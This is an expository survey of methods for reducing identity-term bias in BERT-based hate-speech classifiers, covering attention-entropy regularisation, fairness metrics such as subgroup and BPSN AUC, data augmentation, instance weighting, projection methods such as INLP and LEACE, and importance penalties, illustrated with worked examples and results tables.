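# Attention-entropy penalties for debiasing transformer text classifiers

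## Background: word-driven errors, attention entropy and measures of bias

An attention-entropy penalty is an addition to a text classifier's training, meant to keep the classifier from judging a text by one or two words. Most of the work on it concerns hate speech, abusive language that attacks a social group. A hate-speech classifier estimates the probability that a post is hateful. *Entropy-based Attention Regularization Frees Unintended Bias Mitigation from Lists* (Attanasio, Nozza and colleagues, 2022) opens its case for the penalty with an example of a common mistake. A classifier may label the sentence "As a Muslim woman, I agree" hateful purely because it contains "Muslim" and "woman", even though nothing in it is hostile. Words that name a social group, like these two, are called identity terms.

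Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, had found the same mistake in classifiers for toxic comments, meaning comments rude or disrespectful enough to drive someone out of a discussion. Early classifiers trained on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages gave "I am a gay man" an unreasonably high toxicity score. They call this unintended bias, which a model has if it performs better on comments containing some identity terms than on comments containing others. They distinguish it from unfairness, which depends on how people use the scores. If a site deletes every high-scoring comment, its users will find it harder to discuss topics that involve the word "gay". If moderators use the same scores only to decide what to review first, comments containing the word may appear sooner than others.

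### Where the errors come from

Much of the cause lies in the training data. In Dixon and colleagues' dataset, "gay" appeared in 3% of toxic comments and 0.5% of all comments. About 9.6% of comments from this source are toxic, so roughly 58% of the comments containing "gay" must have been toxic (author's own calculation from the rounded figures, 0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005). The same calculation for "white" gives about 12%. If a classifier used only the presence of "gay", its best output for comments containing the word would therefore be 0.58, and it would label "I am a gay man" toxic at a 0.5 threshold.

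Neural networks can use a word's context, which would give better predictions than the word alone. Dixon and colleagues argue that when there are too few harmless examples of a word, training provides no error signal that would require the network to distinguish harmless uses from harmful ones, so it relies on the word alone. Learning to predict a label from particular words in the training data, regardless of context, is called lexical overfitting.

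Most teams collect hate speech by searching social media for keywords or hashtags that they associate with it, which makes the skew worse. Random sampling is inefficient because abusive posts are rare. *Detection of Abusive Language* (Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer, 2019) cites an estimate that between 0.1% and 3% of tweets are abusive. Even at the top of that range, annotators would have to label 100,000 tweets to find 3,000 abusive ones. But *Overview of the HASOC track at FIRE 2020* (2021), which describes a shared hate-speech task, warns that keyword searches limit a dataset to the topics and words that its makers happened to remember. If people often attack a group online, most of the posts in the dataset that mention the group will then be attacks on it.

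Wiegand and colleagues traced the consequences in a widely used dataset of about 16,000 tweets, gathered by searching for words likely to accompany abuse. Many of the tweets are about whether women are fit to be football commentators, and many of those are sexist. As a result, the words most strongly associated with abuse in the dataset include "commentator", "football" and "announcer". Wiegand and colleagues trained a simple word-based classifier on the dataset and ran it on 500 new tweets that mentioned football or sport. It flagged 70% of them as abusive, but on manual inspection at most 5% were. Removing just 25 such topic words from the original data lowered the classifier's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 80.5 to 74.7, so some of its apparent skill had come from those words.

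The same problem affects identity terms. In another dataset that Wiegand and colleagues examined, almost 80% of the 256 mentions of "Jew" occur in abusive posts. But the football case is harder to fix with a list of protected words, since nobody would have thought to include "commentator".

Ousidhoum, Song and Yeung (2020) measure this kind of selection in *Comparative Evaluation of Label-Agnostic Selection Bias in Multilingual Hate Speech Datasets*. They extract a dataset's topics automatically and calculate how similar these are to the search words that researchers commonly use to collect data. Attanasio and colleagues applied one of the resulting measures, which runs from 0 to 1, to the three corpora in their experiments. They treat anything above 0.7 as high, and all three scored between 0.85 and 0.88.

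### What a BERT classifier computes

BERT is a language model from Google that many later text classifiers build on. It splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and puts a special token called CLS in front of them. Every token starts as a vector, a list of numbers. The base version of BERT then passes these vectors through twelve layers, and each layer replaces every token's vector with a new one that mixes in information from the other tokens. Within a layer, several attention heads mix this information in parallel, each with its own learned weights. After the last layer, a small classification layer uses the CLS token's vector to compute the probability *p* that the text is hateful. The vectors of "Muslim" and "woman" affect *p* only through the information that the layers mix from them into the CLS vector, directly or by way of other tokens.

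BERT comes with weights that Google trained on a large body of general text. In fine-tuning, a developer trains it further on labelled examples and adjusts the weights to reduce the cross-entropy loss. For a text with label *y* (1 for hateful, 0 for harmless) this loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_C = -\left[\,y\log p + (1-y)\log(1-p)\,\right].$$

The cross-entropy loss for a hateful text is 0.105 when *p* = 0.9 and 2.303 when *p* = 0.1. Because this loss depends only on the probability, it is the same whether the network arrived at 0.9 using the whole sentence or a single slur. An attention-entropy penalty adds a second term to the loss for this reason.

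The mixing works as follows. In each head, a token *i* has a query vector $q_i$, and every token *j* has a key vector $k_j$ and a value vector $v_j$, all of them learned projections of the tokens' current vectors. With the keys collected in a matrix *K*, and $d_k$ standing for the length of a key, the attention weights of token *i* are

$$a_i = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{q_i^{\top}K}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right).$$

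The softmax function exponentiates each number and divides the results by their sum, so the weights are positive and sum to one. The head's output for token *i* is the weighted sum $\sum_j a_{ij}v_j$. If one token has a weight of 0.97, nearly all of the output comes from that token's value vector.

For a sentence of *T* tokens, the weights form a *T* × *T* table. Here is one with invented weights for a four-token sentence, leaving out the special tokens:

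| Token that draws | women | can | vote | too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| women | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| can | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| vote | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| too | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

An attention row contains the weights that one token places on all the tokens of the sentence, and it always sums to one. An attention column contains the weights that all the tokens place on one token, and its sum can range from near zero to *T*. The column for "women" sums to 1.72 and each of the other columns to 0.76.

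### Attention entropy

Shannon entropy measures how evenly a probability distribution spreads. Since an attention row is positive and sums to one, the same formula applies to it:

$$H_i = -\sum_j a_{ij}\log a_{ij}.$$

Entropy is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. The row for "can" has four weights of 0.25, so its entropy is −4 × 0.25 × ln 0.25 = 1.386 nats. The row for "women" has one weight of 0.97, which contributes 0.030 nats, and three weights of 0.01, which together contribute 0.138 nats, so its entropy is 0.168 nats.

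A token's attention entropy ranges from 0, when it attends to only one token, to the logarithm of the number of tokens, when it attends to all of them equally. The maximum is 1.386 nats for four tokens and 4.787 nats for 120 tokens, the length of the longest inputs in Attanasio and colleagues' experiments. A long sentence can therefore have higher entropy than a short one even if its attention is more concentrated relative to its length.

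Attanasio and colleagues use attention entropy as a proxy for how much context goes into a token's new vector, and they penalize low entropy. Entropy is calculated separately for each row of the attention matrix. Suppose "women" spread its weights evenly while "can", "vote" and "too" each placed 0.97 on "women". The row for "women" would have the maximum entropy, but the outputs for the rest of the sentence would still come almost entirely from "women".

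### Template test sets

Unintended bias is hard to detect with an ordinary test set, which usually comes from the same collection as the training data and has the same skew. If most comments containing "gay" in that collection are toxic, a classifier that flags all of them loses little accuracy.

Dixon and colleagues generated test sentences by inserting 50 identity terms into short, labeled templates. "I am X" is labeled harmless and "I hate all X" toxic, whatever term replaces X. The resulting set has 77,000 sentences, about 1,540 per term, and half are toxic. Because every term occurs in the same contexts, if a classifier treats the sentences for "gay" differently from those for "Canadian", the term itself must be responsible. For misogyny, Attanasio and colleagues used smaller template-based sets, with 1,464 English sentences from 12 words for women and 1,908 Italian sentences from 18.

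Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, point out that controlled templates cover only the terms somebody thought of, and miss phrases such as "same-sex marriage" that refer to a group without naming it. They had people label the groups mentioned in 450,000 real online comments, then tested the same toxicity classifiers on the templates and the comments. The comments revealed more bias, and more variation between groups, but the terms that did worst in the templates matched the groups that did worst in the comments. A template set tests a classifier only on the set's own sentence patterns. It is decent evidence about which words cause bias, and weaker evidence about how much bias they cause.

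### Measures that compare scores

Three of the measures in this literature use the AUC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmless text gets a lower score than a randomly chosen hateful one. A value of 1 means that every such pair is in the right order, and random scores give 0.5. No choice of threshold comes into it. For each identity term, Borkan and colleagues divide the test set into the texts that mention the term (the subgroup) and all the others (the background), and compute:

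- subgroup AUC, from the harmless and the hateful texts that mention the term;
- BPSN AUC (background positive, subgroup negative), from the hateful texts without the term and the harmless texts with it, where a low value points to false positives for the term;
- BNSP AUC (background negative, subgroup positive), from the harmless texts without the term and the hateful texts with it, where a low value points to false negatives.

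Take four of Dixon and colleagues' templates, two terms and some invented scores:

| Template | Label | Score with "gay" | Score with "Canadian" |
|---|---|---|---|
| I am X | harmless | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| I am a X person, ask me anything | harmless | 0.75 | 0.20 |
| I hate all X | hateful | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| X people are gross and universally terrible | hateful | 0.95 | 0.80 |

Among the sentences with "gay", both harmless ones score below both hateful ones, so the subgroup AUC is 1. The BPSN AUC compares the harmless "gay" sentences (0.60 and 0.75) with the hateful "Canadian" ones (0.70 and 0.80). Three of the four pairs are in the right order, which gives 0.75. The BNSP AUC is 1. This pattern is typical of a classifier that separates hateful from harmless sentences perfectly within a group but scores the whole group too high. Borkan and colleagues simulated such a shift on a larger scale and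 got nearly the same figures, with a subgroup AUC of 1.0, a BPSN AUC of 0.76 and a BNSP AUC of 1.0. When they made the shift smaller, so that hardly any pairs changed order, the BPSN AUC rose to 0.99. A bias of that size barely affects the AUC measures, but it can still matter to a site if it moves scores across the site's threshold.

Attanasio and colleagues report each measure as an average over all identity terms, which loses some information. If every term has the same number of hateful and harmless sentences, the average BPSN AUC equals the average BNSP AUC (author's own derivation). Both averages cover the same comparisons, between the hateful sentences of one term and the harmless sentences of another, for every ordered pair of different terms. In the example, the BPSN AUC is 0.75 for "gay" and 1 for "Canadian", the BNSP AUC is 1 for "gay" and 0.75 for "Canadian", and both averages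 are 0.875. The two columns are identical in every row of Attanasio and colleagues' results for English and Italian misogyny. The three reported averages therefore provide only two distinct measures, and a reader cannot infer from them whether a classifier's errors are mainly false positives or false negatives.

Later work also uses an older measure from Dixon and colleagues, the pinned AUC equality difference. For each term, they mix the texts that mention it with an equally large sample of the whole test set and compute the AUC of the mixture, called the pinned AUC. They then add up the distances between these values and the overall AUC, so zero is best. The mixing can reveal bias that the plain AUC misses. In their simulated example, a model scores all comments with the word "short" too high, yet the plain AUC is 0.93 for "tall", "average" and "short" alike. The pinned AUC is 0.79 for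 "short" and 0.84 for the other two. Borkan and colleagues later reported that the pinned version is unreliable when groups differ in their share of toxic comments, and replaced it with the measures above.

### Measures that compare decisions

Zayed, Mordido and colleagues (2023), in *Should We Attend More or Less?*, who studied whether raising attention entropy really makes classifiers fairer, mainly use demographic parity. They run a classifier on template sentences twice, once with the gender words as they stand (*z* = 0) and once with the gender words flipped (*z* = 1), and compare how often it predicts the toxic or sexist class ($\hat{y}$ = 1):

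$$\mathrm{DP} = 1 - \left|\,p(\hat{y}=1\mid z=1) - p(\hat{y}=1\mid z=0)\,\right|.$$

The fairest value of demographic parity is 1. If the classifier flags 60 of 100 sentences in the original wording and 45 after the swap, demographic parity is 1 − (0.60 − 0.45) = 0.85.

Zayed and colleagues acknowledge that their templates are simple and leave out non-binary identities, and that the measure compares only averages. Comparing averages can hide changes in which sentences are flagged. Suppose that half of the 100 sentences are hateful, and that the classifier flags 48 hateful and 12 harmless ones in the original wording, but 40 hateful and 20 harmless ones after the swap. It flags 60 each time, so demographic parity is a perfect 1, although the false positive rate has risen from 24% to 40%. A classifier that flagged everything would also score 1, so demographic parity means little without a measure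 of accuracy. Zayed and colleagues also compute the same measure separately for hateful and for harmless sentences (equality of opportunity) and average the two results (equality of odds). In the example, all three values are 0.84. They also report a pinned AUC equality difference for other social groups, but describe its per-group AUC as covering only the texts about the group, without the mixing. Taken literally, this description would give "tall", "average" and "short" identical values.

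Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, work with real comments and use measures on which lower is better. Their group disparity takes some performance figure for each group, such as accuracy, the false positive rate or the false negative rate, and adds up the distances from the groups' average:

$$\mathrm{Disp} = \sum_{g}\left|\,\mathrm{metric}_g - \overline{\mathrm{metric}}\,\right|.$$

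If accuracy is 90% on comments about Christians, 85% on comments about Jews and 80% on comments about Muslims, the average is 85% and the disparity is 5 + 0 + 5 = 10 points. Disparities in false positive and false negative rates are calculated the same way. With two groups, the sum equals the gap between them, but with three it can exceed the largest gap (accuracies of 90%, 90% and 75% give 20 points). Wang and colleagues use three groups for religion and two each for race and gender, so their figures for religion are not strictly comparable with the others.

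Wang and colleagues measure individual unfairness one comment at a time. They take the probability that the classifier gives to its predicted label, replace the words for the group in the comment with words for each of the other groups, and measure the distance between the original probability and the average of the new ones. For example, if a comment about Muslims gets a probability of 0.70 for "toxic", and the same comment gets 0.40 about Christians and 0.60 about Jews, the average of the two replacements is 0.50 and the individual unfairness is 0.20. The classifier's score is the average over the whole test set. Because the formula averages the new probabilities before taking the distance, opposite changes cancel. If the replacements had scored 0.50 for Christians and 0.90 for Jews, the comment would count as perfectly fair.

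## Earlier remedies: changed data, projected representations and lists of words

When Attanasio and colleagues proposed their attention-entropy penalty, entropy-based attention regularisation (EAR), in 2022, developers could already reduce unintended bias in three other ways. They could change the training examples, remove information about a group from the model's internal vectors, or add a loss term that penalises reliance on particular words. Attanasio and colleagues object that the existing methods all rely on a set of identity terms. A list of words for women does not reduce bias against religious groups, so developers have to decide before training which vulnerable groups the data mention.

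The methods also act at different stages. In *FairLangProc*, a software package of debiasing methods, Pérez-Peralta, Benítez-Peña and Lillo (2025) sort methods by whether they curate the training data, modify the learning procedure or change a trained model's outputs. Changing the data or adding a loss term requires a full round of training, but a developer can add a projection to a finished network and retrain at most its last layer.

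### Changing the training data

Data-based debiasing weakens the link between identity terms and labels before training starts. Take an invented training comment, "Gay people ruin everything", labelled toxic:

| Method | What the classifier trains on |
|---|---|
| Added examples | the original, plus harmless comments such as "My gay brother teaches chemistry" |
| Counterfactual augmentation | the original, plus "Straight people ruin everything" (toxic) |
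| Counterfactual substitution | either the original or the swapped version, chosen at random |
| Deletion | "people ruin everything" (toxic) |
| Instance weighting | the original, with its loss multiplied by 0.17 |

Dixon and colleagues added harmless comments containing the identity terms that were over-represented in toxic ones. This took 4,620 extra comments for their Wikipedia data, according to *Demographics Should Not Be the Reason of Toxicity* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2020). The added comments need the right identity terms, labels and lengths, which makes them expensive to collect. In 2020, Lees and colleagues avoided the labelling work by taking sentences from Wikipedia articles and assuming they were harmless.

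Counterfactual augmentation adds a copy of each training sentence with the identity terms swapped, so it requires a partner for each term but no newly collected texts. *An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques* (Meade, Poole-Dayan and Reddy, 2021) gives the example "the doctor went to the room and he grabbed the syringe", which is copied with "she" in place of "he". When every sentence is copied, both terms of a pair occur equally often with each label, so the term alone no longer predicts the label. Counterfactual substitution replaces the original sentence with the swapped one, which keeps the dataset the same size. It does this for a random half of the texts, because swapping all of them would transfer the skew from one group to the other.

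Zhang and colleagues point out that swapping assumes that the rest of a sentence is equally likely with either term, and that the label depends only on the rest. The first assumption fails for "He gives birth", which is less likely than "She gives birth". The second fails for "Women belong in the kitchen", because it draws on an old prejudice and "Men belong in the kitchen" does not, yet augmentation gives both the same label. Swapping also becomes impractical when there are many groups.

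Deleting words prevents a classifier from relying on them directly, but other words carry some of the same information. De-Arteaga and colleagues tested this in 2019 with classifiers that predict people's professions from short online biographies. The true positive rate for a profession is the share of its actual members whom the classifier labels correctly, and the gap is the women's rate minus the men's. This gap tends to favour women more in professions with a larger share of women. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) reports a correlation of 0.896 between the gap and the share of women for a classifier that adds up word vectors. For biographies without names and pronouns, it cites De-Arteaga and colleagues' figure of 0.71, so much of the correlation remained after the deletion.

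### Instance weighting

Zhang and colleagues leave every text as it is and change how much it counts. They imagine an unbiased collection of texts, with distribution *Q*, in which identity terms do not predict the label. The real dataset, with distribution *P*, is a skewed sample from it. A text with label *y* and identity terms *z* gets the weight

$$w = \frac{Q(y)}{P(y\mid z)}.$$

For *Q*(*y*), Zhang and colleagues use the label's share of the whole dataset, which is 9.6% for toxic comments. Of the 868 Wikipedia comments containing "gay", 57.4% are toxic, so each toxic one gets a weight of 0.096 / 0.574 = 0.17 and each harmless one 0.904 / 0.426 = 2.12. Toxic comments then make up 9.6% of the total weight for "gay", as they do in the whole dataset. This is the author's own calculation, which ignores the other identity terms and the comment lengths that Zhang and colleagues also include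 in *z*.

They prove that the expected weighted loss on the real data equals the expected ordinary loss on the imagined data. The main condition is that a text's chance of entering the dataset depends only on its label and its identity terms. They acknowledge that they ignore selection by topic, which is a problem for data collected by keyword. Weights calculated for "women" would not correct a dataset in which "football" predicts abuse. Weighting also adds no new contexts. The roughly 370 harmless comments with "gay" count for more, but a classifier still has no others to learn from.

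Zhang and colleagues tested the method by training small pre-BERT neural networks and running them on template test sets. They measured the false positive equality difference (FPED), which is the sum, over all identity terms, of the absolute difference between the term's false positive rate and the overall rate. The false negative equality difference (FNED) is the same sum for false negative rates, and zero is the best score on both.

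| Training data | Method | FPED | FNED | AUC on templates | AUC on ordinary test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexist tweets | none | 0.147 | 0.204 | 0.673 | 0.920 |
| Sexist tweets | gender swapping | 0.047 | 0.050 | 0.651 | 0.911 |
| Sexist tweets | weighting | 0.057 | 0.086 | 0.686 | 0.897 |
| Wikipedia comments | none | 7.413 | 3.673 | 0.952 | 0.960 |
| Wikipedia comments | added examples | 5.294 | 3.073 | 0.960 | 0.959 |
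| Wikipedia comments | weighting | 4.798 | 2.491 | 0.961 | 0.956 |
| Civil Comments | none | 3.088 | 3.317 | 0.993 | 0.928 |
| Civil Comments | added examples | 0.180 | 3.111 | 0.999 | 0.928 |
| Civil Comments | weighting | 0.085 | 2.538 | 0.999 | 0.922 |

The sums cover two genders for the tweets and 50 terms for the comments, so they are not comparable across datasets. For Wikipedia comments, dividing the FPED by 50 gives an average distance of 15 percentage points per term without treatment, 11 with added examples and 10 with weighting (author's own calculation). Both methods reduced the bias there but left most of it. On the Civil Comments data, 1.8 million comments from a commenting platform, the difference in false positives nearly disappeared. Weighting also cut the overall false positive rate on the templates from 3.5% to 0.1% without raising the false negative rate. The changes in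 FNED on that dataset were not statistically significant.

Swapping gave the most even error rates on the tweets. It also had the lowest AUC on the templates, though not significantly lower than the untreated classifier's. With AUCs around 0.67, all three classifiers were poor at separating sexist from harmless template sentences.

### Counterfactual training on Dutch hate speech

More recent evidence comes from Bauer, Kaushal and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Fairness Assessment of Dutch Hate Speech Detection*. They started with BERTje, a Dutch version of BERT, fine-tuned on a hate-speech dataset, and drew up a list of 85 Dutch terms for social groups. A direct translation of an English list would not have worked, since it would lack groups such as Moroccans, a common target in the Netherlands. They found 2,649 posts with at least one of the terms and generated swapped versions in four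 ways:

- a large language model replaced the group term with another of its own choice (15,175 posts);
- the language model chose the replacement from the list (21,562);
- a program tried every listed term and kept the sentences that the language model GPT-2 rated at least as probable as the original (49,104);
- a program took replacements from a dictionary sorted by type of group and part of speech (20,393).

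They then fine-tuned the classifier further on each set. For the test, they inserted the 85 terms into 17 toxic and 17 harmless templates, such as "destroy X" and "hug X", and measured how much the classifier's output changed when one term replaced another, with a smaller change counting as fairer.

| Classifier | Toxic templates | Harmless templates | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.11 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
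| Language model, free choice | 0.26 | 0.011 | 0.13 |
| Language model, listed terms | 0.32 | 0.001 | 0.16 |
| GPT-2 filter | 0.20 | 0.001 | 0.10 |
| Dictionary | 0.28 | 0.003 | 0.14 |

The choice of group almost stopped mattering on harmless sentences but mattered two to three times as much as before on toxic ones. This effect on toxic sentences grew for every type of group except skin colour, and for religion it grew roughly tenfold, from 0.02 to between 0.20 and 0.25. The increase is not visible in the average or in other summary figures. Accuracy on ordinary posts rose from 75% to between 77% and 79%, and the difference in how often the classifier flagged each group fell from 0.38 to between 0.06 and 0.18. A site that used one of the new classifiers would wrongly flag fewer harmless posts about minorities, but its protection against attacks would depend more on which group the attack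 named.

Bauer and colleagues suspect that unrealistic counterfactuals are the cause. The GPT-2 filter let through "coming out as young" as a replacement for "coming out as female". The language model with the fixed list changed the idiom "iemand zwart maken" (literally "to make someone black", meaning to discredit them) to "iemand wit maken", which makes no sense in Dutch. But it is unclear why such noise would harm only the toxic templates. A general drop in scores could also explain the result. If the original classifier scored most toxic templates far above the threshold, the group term would rarely change its decision, and a drop would bring many of these templates close enough to the threshold for the term to matter. The gap figures are not enough to test this explanation, because they do not show how many toxic sentences each classifier caught.

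### Removing directions from the vectors

Projection-based debiasing edits the vectors that a model computes from the texts. Suppose that the vectors of sentences about men and about women differ along a direction *v*, a vector of length 1. The inner product ⟨*h*, *v*⟩, which multiplies matching entries and adds up the results, gives the distance that a sentence's vector *h* extends along *v*. Projection subtracts that part. For several perpendicular directions, the new vector is

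$$\hat{h} = h - \sum_{j}\langle h, v_j\rangle\, v_j.$$

If a sentence has the vector *h* = (3, 1) and the single direction to remove is *v* = (0.6, 0.8), their inner product is 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6, and the part of *h* along *v* is 2.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.56, 2.08). Subtracting it leaves (1.44, −1.08), whose inner product with *v* is zero. A sentence with the vector (3.6, 1.8), one unit further along *v*, gives the same result, so later layers cannot distinguish the two.

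The difficulty is finding the right directions. In *Towards Debiasing Sentence Representations*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2020) propose a method, now usually called SentenceDebias, that needs a list of matching words, such as "man" and "woman" for gender or "synagogue", "church" and "mosque" for religion. They collected sentences containing these words from Wikipedia, Reddit, film reviews and transcripts of speech, and made a copy of each with the matching word. They ran all the sentences through BERT and chose the directions to remove using principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. For this to work, the analysis has to centre each pair of sentences on the pair's own mean, so that mainly the gender difference remains. Their written formula instead centres each gender's vectors on that gender's mean, which, taken literally, would remove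 the average gender difference before the search begins (author's own observation).

They evaluated the result with the Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT), which compares how close sentences with male and female words are to sentences about topics such as careers and family. An effect size of zero means no difference. Over six gender tests, the average absolute effect size for BERT fell from 0.354 to 0.256. Results improved on five tests but worsened on one, from 0.108 to −0.437. Accuracy at classifying the sentiment of film reviews fell from 92.7% to 89.1%. One likely reason is that the method removes gender from every sentence, including ones where it belongs, such as "she gave birth to me". A developer also has to estimate the directions again after each round of fine-tuning.

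### Iterative nullspace projection

Ravfogel and colleagues replace hand-picked word pairs with labels. Their method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), needs a set of vectors and the protected attribute for each. It has three steps:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the attribute from the vectors.
2. Project the vectors onto the classifier's nullspace, the set of vectors for which its weighted sum is zero. This removes the direction that the classifier used.
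3. Train a new classifier on the projected vectors and repeat until none predicts the attribute better than chance.

"Null It Out" tested iterative nullspace projection (INLP) on word vectors with a strong male or female association. A linear classifier initially separated the two groups perfectly. Removing ten directions defined by pairs such as "he" and "she" lowered accuracy to 80.7%, while ten rounds of INLP lowered it to 54.4%. This is decent evidence that a short list of word pairs misses much of what the vectors encode about gender. After 35 rounds, linear accuracy was 49.3%, no better than guessing, but a neural network with one hidden layer still recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy.

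For a text classifier, Ravfogel and colleagues apply the projection just before the last layer, then retrain only that layer. They tested this on 393,423 biographies, using BERT's CLS vectors and up to 300 rounds of projection. The typical true positive rate gap between women and men (the root mean square over 28 professions) fell from 0.184 to 0.095, and accuracy fell from 80.9% to 75.2%. The correlation between each profession's gap and its share of women fell from 0.883 to 0.470. For the word-vector classifier, the same correlation fell to 0.425 with names and pronouns left in the text, compared with 0.71 after deleting them.

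INLP lowers accuracy more when the data are more skewed. Another of the paper's experiments involved classifying the sentiment of tweets in African American English and Standard American English. When each dialect made up half of the happy tweets, INLP lowered accuracy from 76% to 75% and the gap from 0.19 to 0.16. When 80% of the happy tweets were in African American English, it lowered accuracy from 84% to 67% and the gap from 0.45 to 0.15.

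### What linear erasure guarantees

INLP can remove hundreds of directions, but later work showed that fewer are enough. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, found that one projection, along the line between the two groups' mean vectors, protected gender against linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and disturbed the rest of the vector space less. Belrose and colleagues (2023) explain why in *LEACE*. They prove that a linear predictor of the group can do no better than a constant one, under any convex loss such as cross-entropy, if and only if all groups have the same mean vector. For two groups, removing one direction is enough to make the means equal.

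Their method, least-squares concept erasure (LEACE), makes the means equal while changing the vectors as little as possible on average. With *W* as a whitening matrix, which rescales the data to have equal variance in every direction, and *P* as the projection onto the directions in which the whitened data correlate with the attribute, the new vector is

$$r(x) = x - W^{+}PW\,(x - \mathbb{E}[X]).$$

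The formula centres the vector, whitens it, isolates the part that correlates with the attribute, undoes the whitening with the matrix *W*⁺, and subtracts the result from the original vector.

The guarantee holds exactly on the data used to calculate the projection, but only approximately on new texts. It also covers only averages. If three comments about men score 0, 0 and 0.9 and three about women score 0.3 each, the means are equal, but a threshold of 0.5 flags one comment about men and none about women.

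The guarantee also does not cover nonlinear classifiers. Suppose a vector has only one entry, which is −1 or 1 equally often for comments about men and 0 for comments about women. Both means are zero, so a linear classifier trained with cross-entropy would give every comment the same probability. A small neural network could separate the groups perfectly by checking whether the entry is zero. *Shielded Representations* (2023) addresses this weakness with a version of INLP that takes its directions from the gradients of a neural network. Belrose and colleagues doubt that any method can block every nonlinear classifier without destroying useful information, unless the developer knows in detail how the data arose.

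Even a linear classifier can remain biased after erasure. On BERT vectors of the biographies, Belrose and colleagues used LEACE to lower the true positive rate gap from 0.198 to 0.084, while accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. When they refitted the profession classifier on the erased vectors, accuracy rose to 78.1%, but the gap rose to 0.158, undoing about two thirds of the reduction (author's own calculation). The gap can grow back because LEACE equalises the means of men and women over all biographies, while the gap compares men and women within each profession. Ravfogel and colleagues had anticipated this problem. In their classification experiments, each INLP round used examples from one randomly chosen class, such as nurses only. That may be why their gap stayed low after they retrained the last layer, though they lost more accuracy.

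He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, prove that this conflict is unavoidable when the label and the attribute are associated. Suppose, for example, that 60% of the comments mentioning a group are toxic, compared with 10% of other comments. If erasure removed information about the group within each label, all toxic comments would have the same mean vector $m_1$, whether or not they mentioned the group, and all harmless comments would have the same mean $m_0$. The mean for comments mentioning the group would then be $0.6m_1 + 0.4m_0$, and the mean for the others would be $0.1m_1 + 0.9m_0$. These are equal only if $m_1 = m_0$, in which case a linear classifier cannot detect toxicity. So a projection that gives the two groups the same overall mean must either leave information about the group within each label or destroy the linear signal for the task.

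He and colleagues tested this on image vectors, not text. Across 85 pairs of face attributes, information about the sensitive attribute remained within each label after LEACE in all four models they tried. The proof uses only mean vectors, so it also applies to a text classifier with a linear last layer. Their variant of LEACE equalises the groups separately within each label. On chest X-rays, it recovered most of the accuracy that linear classifiers had lost under LEACE, but fitting it requires both the label and the sensitive attribute for every example.

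### Augmentation and projection on the same model

Meade and colleagues compared several of these methods on BERT before any fine-tuning for a task, with separate versions for gender, race and religion. These are the average absolute SEAT effect sizes:

| Method | Gender | Race | Religion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.620 | 0.620 | 0.492 |
| Counterfactual augmentation | 0.722 | 0.569 | 0.339 |
| SentenceDebias | 0.434 | 0.612 | 0.439 |
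| INLP | 0.204 | 0.639 | 0.460 |

INLP was by far the best method for reducing gender bias but did not usefully reduce racial bias. Augmentation made gender bias worse and helped most with religion. A developer could not have used the gender results, which dominate this literature, to predict what would work for another group.

These figures are weak evidence about classifiers, since SEAT measures associations in the vectors rather than errors on real texts. Meade and colleagues also warn that a good score on such tests does not show that a model is unbiased. They fine-tuned the gender-debiased models on standard language tasks and found little loss in performance. BERT averaged 77.7 without debiasing, 77.5 with augmentation and 76.8 with INLP. They suggest that fine-tuning lets a model relearn information that debiasing removed. If so, fine-tuning on skewed hate-speech data could also bring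 back the bias.

### Penalising the importance of listed words

Kennedy, Jin and colleagues changed the training loss, as EAR later did, in *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation* (2020). Their BERT classifier had labelled as hateful a *New York Times* sentence stating that for many Africans "the most threatening kind of ethnic hatred is black against black". They wanted the classifier to give a word like "black" no weight of its own but still use its meaning in context.

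To measure a word's importance they use an existing method called sampling and occlusion (SOC). Let *s*(*x*) be the classifier's raw output for "hate" minus its raw output for "not hate". SOC replaces the words near the word *w* with alternatives from a language model, then compares the score with *w* present and with *w* masked. The importance of *w* is the average difference over many such contexts:

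$$\phi(w) = \mathbb{E}_{x_\delta}\left[s(x) - s(x\setminus w)\right],$$

where $x_\delta$ stands for the sampled surroundings. Suppose that masking "black" lowers the score by 1.5, 1.2 and 0.9 in three sampled contexts. Its importance is then 1.2. Because the surroundings vary, this figure reflects what the word contributes by itself and not what it contributes in one particular phrase.

The training loss adds the squared importance of every word in the text that is also on a list *S*:

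$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_C + \alpha\sum_{w\in x\cap S}\phi(w)^2.$$

In the example, with α = 0.1, "black" adds 0.1 × 1.44 = 0.144 to the loss. Because the importance is squared, the penalty also applies when a listed word makes a text look harmless.

Kennedy and colleagues trained on 24,353 posts from Gab, a social network with a high rate of hate speech. They compiled a list of 25 group terms from the words with the most weight in a simple classifier for the same data. To measure false positives, they collected 12,500 *New York Times* articles containing these terms and assumed that none was hateful. They compared SOC with deleting the listed words and with plain occlusion, which masks a word without varying its surroundings. The figures are percentages, averaged over ten runs:

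| Training | F1 on Gab | Recall on Gab | Accuracy on news articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT alone | 67.9 | 66.8 | 77.8 |
| Listed words deleted | 63.4 | 60.1 | 89.8 |
| Plain occlusion, α = 0.1 | 64.1 | 69.7 | 89.4 |
| SOC, α = 0.1 | 69.5 | 69.0 | 83.2 |
| SOC, α = 1.0 | 66.7 | 69.4 | 90.1 |

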